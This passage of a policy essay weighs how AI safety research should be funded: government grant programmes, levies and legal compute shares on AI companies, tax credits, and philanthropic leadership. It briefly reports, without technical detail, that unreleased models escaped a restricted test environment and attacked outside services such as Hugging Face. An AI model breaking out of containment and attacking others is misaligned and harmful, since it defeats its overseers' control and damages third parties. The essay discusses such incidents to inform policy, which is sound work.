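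The argument that governments should wait until there are enough competent reviewers was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Britain's AI Security Institute has since found enough for two large calls for proposals. Reviewers remain scarce for the most specialised work, but a public programme can train more by hiring young researchers to assess proposals alongside experienced reviewers.

It is harder to say when a method has been tested enough. Researchers can show that a technique detects deception in today's models, but they can't test it on a much more capable model until that model exists. A government that insisted on full proof would wait until the danger had arrived. Governments could reasonably ask for weaker evidence, such as a showing that the method still works when another team tries it on a model its inventors have never used.

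In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, proposed a compromise: measures that would cost little or bring other benefits even if the risks of automated AI research turned out to be low. One was a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models. The University of Oxford put the budget of the center's predecessor at $10 million in 2024, compared with $6.7 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.

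The institute also wants NSF and the military research agency DARPA to fund research on verification, meaning ways to check what developers are doing with their computers. Donors would pay for prizes that the government centre would run. Such a programme would give officials experience with the subject before they had to manage a much larger budget. It would be useful whether the large grants started next year or in ten years.

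### Making AI companies pay

Companies that develop advanced AI create the risk and have far more money than public research agencies. Bengio and colleagues wrote that a company that leaves society to deal with AI's harms is like a manufacturer that saves money by releasing waste into rivers. The usual remedy for pollution is to make the polluter pay.

Some industry leaders accept part of this argument. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Lockwood quotes, that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on the risks of AI systems acting on their own. He thought that "the only solution is legislation", either to change companies' behaviour directly or give them reasons to do the research, but he did not specify a levy there.

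A levy would take money from companies and let a public body choose the research. A legal duty would make companies do the research themselves or pay someone else to do it. Company staff can study unreleased models, which university researchers usually cannot, but they would be studying their own employer's products. A government might therefore want both a levy and a legal duty.

American politicians have proposed several taxes on AI, but mostly for purposes other than safety research. According to Fortune (2026), Senator Ron Wyden would use some of the revenue from a new excise tax to help workers displaced by AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax based partly on the energy used by data centres, with the proceeds also going to workers. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on three AI companies that would give Americans shares in them. Supporters of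 a safety levy would have to compete with these proposals to tax the same companies.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the most detailed plan for a legal duty. It proposes that, once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies should use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. They could instead donate the safety share to non-profits. The remaining 5 per cent would go to capability research. By comparison, Gan's model starts with 5 per cent for safety and 50 per cent for capability research.

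The difficulty is that safety research can also make AI more capable. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and doubts that a regulator could separate the two, because AI companies know much more about their own work than a regulator would.

Its solution is to make companies publish the results, and most of the code, from the safety share. A company that secretly used $100 million of this computing power to find a faster training method would pay the full cost and then have to give the method to its competitors, so it would do better to use its capability budget. Auditors would check that the company had published the work, which is easier than deciding whether it was really about safety.

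However, companies would be reluctant to use their newest models and code in experiments they had to publish, so researchers might learn little about the systems that matter most. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions. It would start with a share of about 5 per cent, small enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the share only if the research proved useful.

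Gan's model supports similar caution, because its case for fixing a share early fails if safety research also speeds up capability research. The loss from fixing the share early then depends on the size of that effect, and a government that misjudges it may choose a poor share.

Gan also asks who would lose out, since a company can take computing power for safety either from its customers or from capability research. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research ends and its chips become available to customers. In Gan's main case, capability research is the better source if customers would get less than 63.5 per cent of the computing power after that day. If they would get more, they would lose so much from the delay that it is better to take the computing power from them at the start.

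The answer also depends on how much a company spends on research today. One leading developer's 2026 accounts suggest that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan finds that, with a research share that high, capability research is the cheaper source even if customers could use every chip it released. A law that set only a safety share would let the company choose the source, and it might serve its customers less well rather than fall behind a competitor. The AI Futures Project's separate minimum for customers would prevent this.

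Requiring every leading developer to spend the same share also makes it harder for a hostile government to single out one company. The AI Futures Project prefers, as an ideal, to limit each company's overall level of risk, but it admits that such a government could abuse that system by pressuring assessors to find that a company it disliked was dangerous.

Tax credits are a gentler alternative. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a 25 per cent credit for companies' spending on AI security research and responsible development. According to Axios (2025), a company would have to spend more than in the previous year and publish its findings. These conditions make it harder to claim money for old work, but the cost to the government also depends on which spending the credit covers. If it covered all qualifying research, a company that raised its spending from $100 million to $101 million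 could claim about $25 million, compared with $250,000 if it covered only the increase.

Companies would still be tempted to relabel existing spending as safety research. The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal lists eight kinds of qualifying research, including data privacy, governance and protection against unauthorised access. Most companies already pay for some of these to protect their business. TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025) criticised companies' safety spending as small and partly "safety-washing". A generous credit could reward that practice.

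A tax credit is also a form of public funding, because other taxpayers have to replace the lost revenue. In *Racing to Safety*, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose recovering some of it by taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers and spending the money on public safety programmes. That brings back the problem of deciding which developers are unsafe. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* argues more simply that credits are politically easier, because the technology industry has strongly resisted legal requirements but has less reason to oppose a subsidy. This may be true, but then credits are attractive partly because the companies do not pay for them.

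### Leaving the lead to philanthropy

Berger best represents the donors who want to keep leading. He told Smith that AI safeguards are a natural subject for philanthropy because governments will not move as fast and companies should not regulate themselves. He also thinks donors are well placed to support causes that have a good ethical argument but lack paying customers and the support of most voters. AI safety was such a cause ten years ago, when, he said, it "seemed a lot weirder".

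Berger's best example is Redwood Research. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood to help analyse the incident. Coefficient had helped start Redwood years earlier and given it $36 million the previous November. Berger said the organisation clearly would not exist without philanthropy, and no government had built an equivalent that OpenAI chose to call.

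Foundations can also create projects that nobody has applied to run. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes how staff write a plan for a new organisation and then look for someone to found it. A public agency that did this would probably face complaints that it had chosen the winner in advance. Berger also pointed out that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, so governments with a larger budget might still lack people who could spend it well.

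The usual objection to private funding is that it lets a few rich people and their advisers decide what the field studies. Coefficient already supplies most of the private money. Pirate Wires, a technology news site often critical of effective altruism, expects many of the new AI fortunes to pass through a small group of organisations such as Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy. If their staff think an idea is unpromising, a researcher may have no other funder to turn to.

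Reich's objection would apply even if those staff always chose well. He sees large-scale giving as a way to turn private wealth into public influence, and thinks it deserves scrutiny like any other form of power. Berger replied that large gifts are not so different from small ones, since both express a person's view of how to improve the world. He added that governments neglect people who cannot vote for them. American politicians, for example, have little electoral reason to fund a malaria vaccine, because it mostly helps people in other countries.

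That reply works less well for AI safety. A dangerous AI system could harm voters in the United States and Britain, and they can elect governments that take the risk seriously. The case for private leadership must therefore rest mainly on donors' speed and willingness to take risks. These are good reasons for donors to make the first grants, but they do not show that public agencies should stay out afterwards. A second funder with its own reviewers would give rejected researchers another chance and weaken any one organisation's control of the agenda.

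### Whether public money would be more independent

Private money for AI safety increasingly comes from the wealth AI companies create. At the July debate, Berger said the expected giving depended on the value of "two specific and potentially volatile companies", OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan gives the example of Redwood, which helped investigate an OpenAI failure. If such an investigation alarmed investors, it could reduce the wealth that funds later investigations.

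Rich donors may also give much more slowly than people expect. Reich said that in earlier booms the wealthy continued to give about 1 to 1.5 per cent of their assets a year. At that rate, the $400 billion in assets that Berger considered plausible would produce $4 billion to $6 billion a year for all causes, compared with $40 billion if donors gave 10 per cent.

Public money does not depend directly on the price of these shares, but it can also be cut or withheld. Berger noted that the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid came to about $40 billion a year, as much as the projected giving from AI wealth. NSF withheld money that Congress had intended for research, and Britain's AI Security Institute faces a 9 per cent cut. Private funding for AI safety grew rapidly over the same period. Recent experience therefore gives little reason to think that governments are the steadier funder, although researchers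 also lost private grants from FTX in 2022.

A better argument for public money is that governments and donors usually cut their spending for different reasons. Suppose each supplies half of a field's budget and has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year. If the two decisions are unrelated, the field has a 1 per cent chance of losing all its funding that year, compared with 10 per cent if it has one funder. It also has an 18 per cent chance of losing half, but it is more likely to survive that than a total loss.

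Donors' and governments' funding decisions are partly related, because a collapse in AI shares could make donors poorer and also persuade ministers that AI no longer needs their attention. A levy on AI companies would strengthen the link, because its revenue would fall with the industry's. If public funding is meant to protect the field from a bad year for AI companies, the money should come from general taxation.

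Researchers also need to be free to reach unwelcome conclusions. A government agency has no shares in AI companies to protect, but many governments are promoting their own AI industries, and public programmes may take company money, as the Alignment Project did. An agency that wanted to fund critical studies of its corporate partners would need a separate budget with none of the partners' money in it.

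### How soon dangerous systems may come

Much of the disagreement is about timing. According to the Institute for Progress, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to automate AI research fully by 2028. In a simple forecast by the research group METR, AI does more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. These dates are for automated research rather than a catastrophe, but such research could make dangerous systems arrive much sooner. The Hugging Face attack shows that developers can already lose control of a model in a limited way.

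A government would have little time to act if the earlier date is right. The Alignment Project took about seven months from launch to announcing its winners. If a similar programme opened in January 2027 and made one-year grants, it would get its final results in the second half of 2028. Legal duties on companies would look more attractive, since companies already have the staff, models and computers. If the technology is 15 years away, governments have time to train people and to let donors test ideas.

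Both sides should revise their views as evidence emerges about how AI improves. The Institute for Progress notes that progress on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work. If new models continued to lag on messier work for several years, people who want large public programmes immediately would have less reason to hurry. If new models kept taking over whole research projects, including the choice of what to study, the case for waiting would be very weak.

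### Whether able researchers lack money

People who want more public funding assume that good researchers are going without it. Many people want to do this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes a policy fellowship, and technical programmes also reject most applicants. But application numbers don't measure how many people could do the work well, and Favaloro once found few excellent projects to fund.

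The Alignment Project could provide better evidence if the AI Security Institute asked a new panel to score the 60 winning proposals and the 41 shortlisted proposals it rejected, without telling the panel which had won. If 20 of the 41 scored as well as typical winners, the first round left about £9 million of good research unfunded, based on the average award. That would be a strong reason to hold a second round. If almost none did, more grants of the same kind would achieve little, and public money should go to training or to attracting experienced people from other fields.

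The institute could also ask what happened to the rejected teams. If most of the good ones soon found private money, a new public programme would mainly change who paid. If most of them returned to their old subjects, supporters of philanthropic leadership would have to explain why wealthy donors hadn't funded them.

### Whether AI can do the research

AI systems may soon do much of the research themselves, which would change what a safety budget needs to buy. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 per cent, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23 per cent.

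The comparison group had only two people, and the problem had a measurable score. Many important questions in AI safety, such as whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well with much more power, have no such score. But if the result holds for more problems, a shortage of researchers would limit the field less. One person with a large computing budget could direct work that used to need a team, and spending a third of a public AI budget on safety would become more realistic.

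People would still have to check the results. If a researcher needs ten days to produce a finding but only two to check one, AI could let that person handle five times as many findings. If checking also takes ten days, because the researcher has to redo every experiment, AI saves no time and may do harm by filling journals with plausible mistakes.

Funders could measure how well experts check AI-written safety studies by giving them a mixture of sound and deliberately flawed ones, then recording how many flaws they find and how long they take. If the experts work quickly and miss little, governments should spend more on computing power, or make companies donate it. If they are slow or miss serious flaws, governments should first pay for more people who can judge the work.
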